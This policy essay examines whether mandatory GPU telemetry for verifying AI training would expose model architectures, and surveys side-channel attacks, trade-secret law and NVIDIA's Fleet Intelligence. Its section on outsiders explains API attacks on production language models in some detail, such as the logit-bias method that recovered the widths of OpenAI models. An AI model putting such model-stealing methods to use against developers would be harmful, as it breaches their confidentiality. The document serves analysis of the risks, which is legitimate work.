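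Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave is 87 to 93% accurate using 24 counters per kernel. They say it distinguishes families of inference workloads, but the published code tests claims about size, so it is unclear exactly what the accuracy figure measures. The 13- to 54-fold slowdown they cite for per-kernel monitoring also comes from Wave. They attribute it to the profiling tool, which NVIDIA designed for debugging kernels, not for continuous use.

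Such a slowdown rules out constant monitoring, but not occasional inspections. Xu and colleagues' test of minimum sizes has the model generate only two tokens and uses the counters from the second. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 45 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-weight model on an A100. At that speed, two tokens would take less than five seconds even if each took 54 times as long as normal. An inspection that short could reveal more about the architecture than months of readings from a facility's electricity meter.

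### What models share and what sets them apart

A monitor that detects training has to work on models absent from its reference recordings. It therefore relies on features that nearly all models share, such as the backward pass and the optimizer update. The same readings also contain the features that differ between models, which someone would need to infer the architecture. The detectors discard most of the data in the readings before they classify the workload.

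| Detector | Readings per window | Statistics it uses | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, 30 seconds | 270 | up to 166 | training or not |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, 5 seconds, full rate | 49 million | 30 | training, inference or non-AI |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, 5 seconds, lowest rate | 190,000 | 24 | training, inference or non-AI |
| Kimpson, 5 seconds | 1 million | 25 | resembles declared work or not |

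A label chosen from two options carries at most one bit of information, and one chosen from three carries at most 1.6 bits. The main dimensions of an architecture take up a few hundred bits, too many for a single label to convey. A monitor that reported only labels would therefore reveal far less than one that passed on its readings. Monfared and colleagues give the GPU test calculations and time the answers, which avoids reading the developer's job at all.

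Differences in hardware also matter more for recovering an architecture than for identifying a job class. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate on a GPU model it had not been trained on, whereas Xiao and colleagues' ModelSpy became much less accurate on a GPU from another generation. This gives a developer some protection against an outsider with different hardware, but it would not protect against a verifier who could make recordings on the developer's own machines, as Kimpson's method requires.

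In 2022, classifiers trained on ordinary monitoring records from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, told ten neural network architectures apart with 95% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari cite research on the Supercloud as evidence that monitors can separate machine learning from other computing. The 95% result is equally good evidence that the records leak information about the model, because the classifiers identified the architecture, not just the kind of job. However, they chose only among architectures they had been trained on, so the result does not show that such records would reveal the dimensions of an unfamiliar model.

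Researchers could test the monitors of electrical current for the same leak without recording anything new, because Gargiulo and Kulp have published their data, which include ten inference recordings of each of the 17 models. A classifier that guessed the model's name at random would be right about 6% of the time, so a much higher score would show that the current identifies the model. A more informative test would be to leave some models out of the training data and try to estimate their number of weights from the current. Thirteen of the 17 models ran with the same batch size and all 17 with texts of the same length, which would make the estimate easier than in a working data centre. If the estimate failed even under these conditions, developers would have much better grounds for accepting this kind of monitoring.

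## How far the laboratory results apply to large training clusters

Most published attacks recovered small, public models running on a single chip. A leading developer trains an unpublished model on thousands of chips, so these attacks do not by themselves show that mandatory telemetry would expose its architecture. The model's scale and novelty make recovery harder, but a verifier would have far better records than the attackers did.

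### A new model is on no list

A closed-set classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of models, cannot identify a model missing from that list. *TEXAS*, a master's thesis by Motta, ran spy programs beside 30 known models on three consumer GPUs and retrained the classifier for each GPU. The classifier identified the broad type of model with an F1 score above 0.90. For individual models, the score ranged from 0.63, where several had similar structures, to 0.96. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reached 97.8% by reading traffic counters on the links between GPUs, but its classifier chose among only 18 applications, some of them scientific simulations.

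Adnan Siraj Rakin argues on the blog Computer Architecture Today that recovering an architecture often amounts to detecting a known design, because most applications use a model from an existing family such as GPT or Llama. That is plausible for a company that has adapted a public model, but detecting known designs doesn't help an attacker whose target is a laboratory that designs its own.

But several of the attacks were not limited to a closed set of known models. Maia and colleagues checked their estimates on 1,804 separate convolutional layers, and Gao and colleagues trained their method on 50,000 recordings of 10,000 architectures. Both methods reconstruct a network layer by layer, so the attacker needs examples of each kind of layer but not of the whole model. A new arrangement of familiar layers is therefore not safe just because nobody has recorded it. A new kind of layer is safer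 because the attacker has no examples of it, which is why ModelSpy had difficulty with unconventional designs. A rival might still notice that part of the model matches no familiar layer and measure how long it runs, but this would not show how the new part works.

Transformers are also easier to describe than the image networks in most of these experiments, because they repeat one block. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimate the number of weights, *N*, from five numbers. Leaving out a negligible term, their formula is

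*N* = 2*Vd* + *L*(2 + 2*r* + 3*f*)*d*²

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *d* the width, *L* the depth, *r* the number of key and value heads per query head, and *f* the inner width of the feed-forward part divided by *d*. For Llama-3-8B, with *V* = 128,256, *d* = 4,096, *L* = 32, *r* = 1/4 and *f* = 3.5, it gives 8.03 billion.

If the width is a multiple of 128 no greater than 16,384 and the model has at most 200 layers, there are 25,600 combinations of width and depth, compared with the 5.4 trillion candidates Yan and colleagues started with for VGG-16. Models that mix several kinds of layer take more numbers to describe, and Ellis and colleagues have not tested their method on such models.

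### Better records than any attacker had

An outsider may not know the developer's batch size or have a similar GPU to test the attack on. The type of GPU can matter. InferNet, for example, lost accuracy on other types. A verifier, however, could require the developer to supply both the batch size and a similar GPU.

The verifier would also have much more data. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system at Alibaba Cloud and gives about 30 seconds as the typical length of a training step there. At that rate, a 90-day run would contain about 260,000 nearly identical steps. Averaging over them would reduce random noise by a factor of about 500, but it would not correct a wrong assumption about, for example, the number of bytes per weight.

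When a developer divides a model among thousands of chips, the site's electricity meter shows only their combined power use. Telemetry from each chip keeps the signals separate, but to infer the model's architecture, an observer still has to know how the developer divided it. Traffic between the chips can reveal this.

### What the traffic depends on

Developers of large models usually combine tensor parallelism (splitting each matrix) and pipeline parallelism (splitting the sequence of layers) with other methods, such as data parallelism and expert parallelism. With data parallelism, the cluster holds several copies of the model, which process different examples and combine their gradients after every step. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

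| Division of the work | When chips exchange data | What the traffic could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Within every layer | Number of layers; width multiplied by the number of tokens |
| Pipeline parallelism | Between neighbouring groups of layers | Number of groups; width multiplied by the number of tokens |
| Data parallelism | Around the end of each step | Number of weights on each chip |
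| Expert parallelism | Before and after the experts in each layer | Use of experts; roughly how many each token uses, if the width is known |

In *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, Dai, Guo and Wang (2024) used data-parallel traffic to reconstruct models during training. They connected three desktop computers by a one-gigabit link. Two trained the model on CPUs rather than GPUs and sent their gradients to the third, which combined them and returned the updated weights. The attacker could see the size and timing of the packets and measure one machine's power use 20,000 times a second.

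The attack works because the backward pass finishes the last layer first, and the training software, MXNet, sends each layer's gradients as soon as they are ready. Short runs of empty packets separate one layer from the next and, within each layer, the weights from the biases (one extra learned number per filter or neuron). The number of biases therefore gives the number of filters, which can be combined with the number of weights to find the filter width. One layer of AlexNet, for example, has 384 biases and 663,552 weights, and the previous layer has 192 filters. Dividing 663,552 by 192 × 384 gives 9, so each filter is 3 by 3 pixels. The power readings supplied the type of each layer and its activation function.

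Dai and colleagues tested 20 small networks, mostly for image recognition, and report more than 90% accuracy for the hyperparameters. For AlexNet, they got the number of filters right in all five convolutional layers but the filter width wrong in two. In a network of ten fully connected layers, they got eight sizes exactly right, but 2,000 became 1,984 and 1,000 became 1,024 because the method rounds to multiples of 64. In five unfamiliar networks, their best classifiers distinguished convolutional from fully connected layers with more than 99% accuracy. However, 97% of those samples were convolutional, so always answering "convolutional" would have been about 97% accurate. The F1 score of about 0.97 is better evidence that the classifiers worked.

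The measurements became more accurate as the layers got larger, with the average error falling from about 70% for the smallest groups of weights or biases to less than 0.0001% for the largest. This suggests that an attacker could measure language models accurately, because their matrices are very large. The attacker could also calculate the width of a square matrix by taking the square root of its number of weights.

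Other features of the experiment do not carry over to a modern cluster. The method handles only networks whose layers form a simple chain, which excludes transformers because they all have shortcut connections. MXNet sent gradients strictly layer by layer only in about the first two steps, and current software usually groups the gradients of several layers into one transfer. Readings taken once a second would also not separate the layers on a faster network, because a 100 MB transfer that takes 0.8 seconds on a one-gigabit link takes 2 milliseconds on a 400-gigabit one.

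### Reading the layout of a large job

Infrequent readings can still show how a developer has divided a model across chips. Alibaba Cloud runs more than 40,000 GPUs for customers whose models it can't see. To find network faults quickly, it needed to know which chips in a job exchange data, and Liu and colleagues worked this out from the traffic through each network card, measured once a second.

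Chips that serve the same part of the model in different copies send data with the same timing pattern. The system groups chips by this pattern, and the size of each group equals the number of copies. In a job with 512 chips and eight copies, it should find 64 groups of eight, so each copy occupies 64 chips. Later pipeline stages send their bursts slightly later, which lets the system distinguish pipeline parallelism from tensor parallelism. Liu and colleagues say the same method can handle expert parallelism, which produces a visibly different traffic pattern.

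A cloud provider has inferred how its customers' models were laid out across chips, at production scale, from coarse readings and without the customers' help. This is the best evidence that spreading a model over many chips does not hide how the developer divided it. The inferred layouts were good enough to cut the list of connections to test by more than 95%. The provider's system found network failures with 98.2% precision, but that figure does not measure how often it inferred the layout correctly.

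The amount of traffic is much more informative when the layout is known. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights, all used for every token, and the developer splits each copy among 64 chips. Each chip holds 6.25 billion weights, whose gradients occupy 12.5 GB at two bytes each. If there are eight copies and the chips combine gradients by passing data around a ring, a common method, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × 12.5 = 21.9 GB per step.

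An observer can reverse this calculation to get 400 billion weights without knowing the batch size. One reading a second is enough, because averaging over a second blurs the timing of a burst but preserves the total. The estimate would be double the true number if each gradient took up four bytes and the observer assumed two. Some software also splits the weights across the copies, which adds traffic. A mixture-of-experts model would need a separate calculation for its experts. None of these studies has tested the estimate on a large language model.

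Width and depth are harder to get from the network cards, because tensor-parallel traffic usually stays inside a server and travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Zhang and colleagues found that NVLink counters show the direction and volume of this traffic, and can do so for each link separately. They tested GPUs at least two generations older than the H100 and left newer versions of NVLink to later work.

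An observer could also predict the traffic of many candidate models and keep those that match the readings. *Poster: Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads* (2025) presents GPTraffic, a tool that predicts a training job's traffic from the model and the network layout. GPTraffic is meant for testing networks without renting a full cluster, but an observer could use a tool like it to make these predictions.

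### What else a cluster's records disclose

Some of the most useful information for a competitor concerns the training run, not the architecture:

- **Length and scale.** Over half of the containers at Alibaba Cloud last less than an hour. Those with more powerful hardware tend to last longer, because customers test on cheaper machines before the real run. The records can therefore separate trials from serious training.
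- **Computing used.** If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion operations a second for 60 days, they perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ in total. For a model with 400 billion weights, the 6 × *N* × *D* rule then gives about 8.6 trillion tokens of training text.
- **Restarts.** A lost connection of more than four seconds can stop a whole job. Frequent restarts suggest unreliable hardware or a problem with the training itself, though traffic alone may not show which.
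- **Layout.** The way a developer divides a model, together with the resulting speed, is engineering knowledge that a rival could copy.
- **Timing.** The end of a very long run, especially if inference on the same scale follows, suggests that a new model is coming.

Other secrets leave little or no trace in telemetry. *Hermes Attack* copied complete models from inference traffic but could not recover the batch size or the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Watching training could reveal the batch size, because a larger batch takes more arithmetic per step. The learning rate changes the numbers in the calculation but not the amount of work, so readings of time, power or traffic would not normally reveal it. For the same reason, these readings would show little about the choice of training texts.

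### What outsiders can already learn

Telemetry adds less if competitors can get the same information elsewhere, and in 2024 they could get part of it by querying models through their public APIs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the exact width of five OpenAI models this way in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

A language model's last layer turns *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width, into a score for every token in a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 tokens. Because each list of scores comes from only *d* numbers, at most *d* lists can be independent, and any further list is a weighted sum of those. An attacker can therefore find *d* by collecting more lists than the model's width could plausibly be and counting how many are independent. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count levelled off at 2,048, which is the model's width.

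OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the probabilities for all tokens by raising a few scores at a time. Finding the width cost $1 or $2 for each of three older models, and $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, but OpenAI's request suggests that it considered even the width of a released model worth protecting.

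OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now show the probability of only the token the model chose, and no longer let customers adjust the scores. Their attack, NightVision, works within these limits. It sends thousands of strange prompts up to a million times each, until the same tokens have appeared in response to many of them, and then estimates the model's width much as Carlini and colleagues did. It estimates the depth from how long the model takes to start answering very long prompts.

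On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the errors in depth and number of weights averaged about 53%, even when the attacker knew the true width. The attack typically needs about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million. The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, and none of the models were commercial. The paper also describes a cheaper method by Li (2026), which uses only a model's text answers and estimates its number of weights from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly.

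Competitors also have less technical sources, such as released weights, published papers and departing engineers. An engineer can explain why a design works, which competitors cannot learn from power or traffic readings.

Compared with attacks through an API, telemetry would mainly provide earlier and more complete information. An API attack cannot begin until customers can use the model, whereas telemetry covers training from the first day and includes failed experiments that never become products. An observer who knows the layout and the number format could also use traffic volumes to estimate the number of weights more accurately than NightVision does.

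How much this disclosure matters depends on the developer. A developer that publishes its weights would lose a few months' secrecy and the privacy of its failed experiments. A developer that rents its chips already exposes much of this information to its cloud provider, so reporting to a verifier would add another recipient. The change would be greatest for a closed laboratory with its own data centre. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, training hardware and training compute from its technical report on the model. Detailed telemetry from a closed laboratory's own data centre could disclose much of the same information before a model's release.

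## Trade secrets under mandatory workload reporting

As of December 2026, the main rules on advanced AI rely on companies' own descriptions of their models, customers or safety practices. The requirement to collect chip readings comes from a supplier instead. NVIDIA has announced that some of its customers must run monitoring software that collects many of the signals researchers have used to identify models. Trade-secret law gives developers some protection once such data leaves their hands, but most of that law developed around documents whose owners knew what they contained.

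### Declarations, licences and audits

EU regulators can request architectural trade secrets directly. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what the provider of a general-purpose model must document, including the architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the computing used in training, and the known or estimated energy use. The provider must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

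The AI Office would learn little from power readings about an honest developer's released model that it could not already request. It could use the readings to check whether the developer's declaration was true, but they would also expose experiments that never reach the market, which the documentation duty does not cover.

Businesses that build on a model are entitled to some of the same information as authorities, in less detail. A form in the Commission's voluntary code of practice (2025) asks developers to give authorities the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, but to give those businesses only a broad range.

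Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. An authority that demanded a detailed power trace to answer a yes-or-no question would have trouble showing that the trace was strictly necessary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not require them to disclose architectures or telemetry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while empowering government bodies to verify it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar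 frameworks.

A developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

US federal policy came closer to workload reporting under Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The order also relied on declarations. Developers had to report current and planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

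The newest federal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the company knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to firms based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau's summary of the rule lists licences, checks on who owns the customers, and reporting conditions for some exports, but does not mention readings from the chips.

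Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cloud company can count these chips from its rental records without looking at what its customers run.

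One licence exemption depends on the workload. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, do not need a licence. A cloud company that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running. A written assurance may be enough, but a company worried about penalties would have a reason to check the telemetry.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could learn a model's architecture from the code or the engineers instead of inferring it from power readings. The White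 House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, who may also gain access to confidential data.

The Chip Security Act concerns where chips are, not what they compute. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, so that officials could tell whether smugglers had diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits.

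Lawmakers are considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support on 3 December for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the package.

The cheapest way to comply may reveal nothing about a model. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains how to locate a chip by timing signals between it and trusted servers. He and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method. The timing gives a chip's rough location but no information about a model's layers. However, the bill defines a mechanism broadly enough to include software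 that collects much more.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already uses a small program on each server, called the agent, to stream readings to an online service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA first presented it as an optional tool that customers could install to find faults and save power. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the US. The stated purpose is to verify the identity and location of chips for export-control audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

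NVIDIA's published list of data for the agent includes all nine signals that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training, and several others that would be more useful for inferring an architecture.

| Data that the agent collects | What someone could infer from it |
|---|---|
| Memory in use on each GPU | Approximate size of the chip's share of the model |
| Bytes sent and received over PCIe | Size of the weights, if the readings cover the moment they load |
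| Bytes sent and received over NVLink | How the operator divides the model within a server |
| Tensor-core activity, with separate figures for integer, half-precision and double-precision work | Number format, and so the likely bytes per weight |
| Power and total energy | Kind of job and, for inference, approximate size |
| GPU serial numbers, host names and IP addresses | Whose machines these are and roughly where |

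The NVLink figures could fill a gap left by network-card readings, which miss most of the traffic inside a server. Take the two models with 6.4 billion weights compared earlier, one with 32 layers of width 4,096 and the other with 128 layers of width 2,048. Suppose eight chips share each model by tensor parallelism and process 4,096 tokens per training step. In the usual scheme, the chips combine partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. If they pass the data around a ring, each chip sends

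2 × 7/8 × tokens × width × 2 bytes

each time, which is 58.7 MB for the wide model and 29.4 MB for the deep one. Over a whole step, each chip sends 7.5 GB for the wide model and 15.0 GB for the deep one.

Total NVLink traffic can distinguish these two models, but memory use cannot, because they have the same number of weights. This result is calculated, not measured. The observer would also need to know the number of tokens per step and how the software divides the work. A low sampling rate would not prevent the inference, because it requires only totals.

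It is unclear how much of this data the neoclouds will have to send. The announcement mentions only identity and location, and NVIDIA's earlier post described the telemetry as customer-managed and customizable. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not given a start date, listed the chips covered, or explained whether the Bureau will receive data outside audits. Most of the secrecy problem would disappear if a neocloud could switch off the workload readings and send only proof of identity and location.

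NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends, and says the agent cannot change a machine's settings. The company also plans to collect anonymous fault data from all users. Removing a customer's name from readings would not remove the traces of a model's architecture, though fault data alone would contain fewer of them.

The neocloud agrees to run the agent, but the developer renting the chips owns the trade secret. The developer has no part in that agreement unless its own contract gives it one.

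### When an architecture is a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has nearly the same requirements. The information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with such information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

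The architecture of an unreleased model should usually qualify as a trade secret if the developer restricts access to it. A released model is a harder case. When outsiders could use the public API to find the exact width of some OpenAI models for a few dollars, a court might have considered that width readily ascertainable. The argument is much weaker now that such attacks cost far more and give only rough estimates.

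"Reasonable measures" do not have to be perfect, but what counts as reasonable depends partly on known risks, and researchers have published many ways to infer architectures from telemetry. A developer that lets a supplier receive detailed telemetry without limiting its use might find it harder to convince a court that it protected the architecture. Reporting to an agency that is legally required to keep the information secret would not normally weaken its case.

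### Secrets in a regulator's files

The leading US case on secrets given to a regulator is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell pesticides. It objected when the law allowed the agency to use that data in considering competitors' applications and to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property, so the government may have to pay if it takes one. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's secrets depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data.

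| Date of submission | Terms of the pesticide law | Supreme Court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Disclosure, or use for a competitor's application, could be a taking |
| From October 1978 | Agency could use and disclose the data on stated terms | No taking |

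A developer's claim for compensation would depend heavily on the wording of the reporting law. If Congress promised to keep telemetry confidential and an agency then published an architecture inferred from it, the developer would have a good claim. The claim would be weaker if the law had warned that the agency might publish such findings.

Later decisions limit how far a government can go with such a warning. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each tobacco brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court treated Monsanto's licence to sell dangerous chemicals as a special benefit, unlike the ordinary right to sell raisins. The approval that the MONITOR Act would require before the release of a dangerous model resembles Monsanto's licence, but permission merely to run a data centre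 may not.

A developer that wins a takings claim receives only compensation, usually after the secret has been disclosed. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block a federal pesticide law because Monsanto could sue for compensation. The developer would also have to prove that officials disclosed its architecture and show what the secret was worth, which is difficult if a rival could have reached a similar design independently.

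Competitors might also try to get telemetry through a public-records request. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Lower courts had long required evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm before they treated commercial information as confidential. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for each shop's yearly income from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

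This helps developers because they would only have to show that they keep power traces private. They would not have to prove that a trace reveals an architecture, which no experiment has yet shown for a large language model. However, a 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, and courts disagree about how much of the old test this restores.

Some procedures for claiming confidentiality suit documents better than telemetry. The Bureau of Industry and Security will keep a comment on its November rule confidential if the company marks each confidential page, cites legal authority for withholding it and supplies a public version. The bureau treats any file whose name lacks the right label as public. Nobody could mark a continuous stream of readings page by page, so a reporting law would have to make the whole stream confidential in advance.

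Federal agencies must generally warn whoever submitted confidential business information before releasing it. If a cloud company submits accelerator telemetry, the warning goes to that company and may never reach the model's developer.

The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn at work. Offenders face dismissal and a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The Act refers to someone "being an officer or employee", so it may not apply to an official who leaves for a rival company and discloses secrets there. The pesticide law closes this gap for its own data by naming former employees, and a telemetry law could do the same. Ordinary trade-secret law would still apply to the former official and the new employer.

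### Inferring a secret from lawful readings

None of these rules fully settles what happens when a recipient lawfully holds telemetry and works out an architecture from it. The recipient has stolen nothing, and the developer never handed over the architecture itself.

The recipient could call this reverse engineering, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly allows. The Supreme Court has described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and working backward to find the process used to make it. The usual example is a company that buys a competitor's machine and takes it apart. But a private training run is not for sale, and the recipient has the readings only because a law or contract required someone to provide them.

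*E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970) shows that lawful observation is not always a defense to a trade secret claim. DuPont was building a plant in Texas for a secret way of making methanol. Before the roof was on, someone hired two photographers to fly over the site and take pictures from which an expert could deduce the process. The photographers argued that they had flown in public airspace, broken no law and owed DuPont no duty. A federal appeals court, applying Texas law, allowed DuPont's claim to proceed. It reasoned that preventing this "school boy's trick" by covering the unfinished plant would have been an enormous expense.

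A chip training a model is similarly exposed, because its current varies with the computation and hiding that variation is expensive. The decision would therefore help a developer against an outsider who takes readings with an antenna and without permission. It is weaker authority against a verifier, because the law would have authorized the verifier to take the readings.

The stronger argument against a verifier is that it breached a duty. Under the 2016 Act, misappropriation includes using a secret that someone acquired in circumstances that created a duty to limit its use. An auditor who received telemetry only to check for undeclared training, and then used it to design a model for another client, would probably breach such a duty. The auditor could argue that the duty covered only the readings, not conclusions drawn from them. A well-drafted rule would remove that defence by also restricting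 the use of anything the recipient derives from the data.

*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) also supports the developer. Compulife let the public request life-insurance quotes from its secret database. A hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court held that even if each quote was public, taking so many could amount to misappropriating the database. By the same reasoning, a recipient could not defend itself merely by pointing out that each power reading was harmless on its own.

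The 2016 Act does not cover otherwise lawful activity by US federal, state or local agencies, so a developer could not use it to sue an agency for an analysis that Congress had authorized. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the EPA photographed a chemical plant from the air after Dow refused an inspection, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Constitution. The Court observed that governments do not generally try to appropriate companies' trade secrets, which is a reasonable assumption about an environmental regulator but not about a rival state.

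Detailed power readings could still raise a constitutional question. Naperville, Illinois, installed meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that collecting this data was a search because it revealed what people did indoors, but that the search was reasonable because the city was not looking for crimes. The court warned that more frequent readings might change its conclusion. Judges have therefore already recognized that power data can reveal other information and that the sampling rate matters legally, but businesses have less constitutional privacy than homes, so a developer would not necessarily win.

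EU law reaches a similar result with clearer wording. The trade-secrets directive allows people to study or test an object they lawfully possess only if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires regulators to keep confidential the information and data they obtain in carrying out their tasks. That seems broad enough to include an architecture they infer as well as one the developer declares.

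### What disclosure could cost

The size of the loss depends mainly on who learns the architecture. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That rate gives a rough upper limit on what a leaked architecture is worth. A rival that gained three months of progress would need about 23% less computing, which would save about $115 million on a $500 million training run.

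A domestic agency has little commercial use for the trade secret, but the secret could be stolen from it. In 2016, hackers entered the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and copied companies' earnings reports before publication. The Commission later accused a group of traders of using 157 of them to make at least $4.1 million. Raw telemetry is harder to interpret than an earnings report because it requires expertise, knowledge of the software and often similar hardware. This makes an archive of readings less attractive to ordinary criminals, but it would be little obstacle to a well-funded laboratory or intelligence service.

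People can also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and the field is small. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to the California office that receives reports under SB 53, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. These moves were not improper, and the report was about public policy rather than company secrets. But an agency that needs people who can interpret telemetry will hire from the same small group as the laboratories, and some of its staff will eventually work for a company whose rivals they monitored.

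A cloud provider that competes with a developer it hosts already sees much of the developer's accelerator telemetry. Mandatory reporting would add risk mainly by making the provider keep detailed readings for longer or analyse them in new ways. The developer has better remedies against a provider than against an agency, because it can write limits into the contract, sue under trade-secret law and take its business elsewhere. It would still have trouble detecting misuse, because an engineer at the provider who learned that the developer had changed its design could redirect the provider's own work without copying a file.

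Fleet Intelligence creates the same conflict one step further up the supply chain. NVIDIA develops its own language models, called Nemotron, and also sets prices and allocates scarce chips among developers. Knowing how heavily each customer uses their chips could help NVIDIA in negotiations even if it never tried to infer an architecture.

A rival state could do the most damage, and the developer would have the fewest remedies against it. A US court generally cannot order a foreign government to stop using what it has learned. The Economic Espionage Act allows prison terms of up to 15 years for people who steal trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, but prosecutors have to catch them, and an inspector acting under a treaty may have legal immunity. The state could also secretly pass the information to its own companies. Confidentiality clauses give little protection here, so a treaty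 would have to limit what inspectors can collect.

### Secrecy as a reason and as an excuse

Companies have good reasons to object to detailed reporting. It would create an archive that thieves might want, and it would burden honest developers most, because dishonest ones could forge many of the readings. It would also add work for companies that have done nothing wrong. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of the server company International Computer Concepts, whose properly vetted customers in Malaysia face a new layer of compliance under the export rules. But he says his company will gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helps customers get approval for GPUs. Some firms evidently value market access more than keeping their readings private.

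Regulators should not accept every objection at face value. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that chip tracking was "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, cites Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, as saying that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

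Claims of confidentiality can become routine. In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of the notices companies filed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on new chemicals contained some information they claimed was confidential. The EPA lacked the resources to challenge many of these claims. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they file them, and most claims expire after ten years unless renewed.

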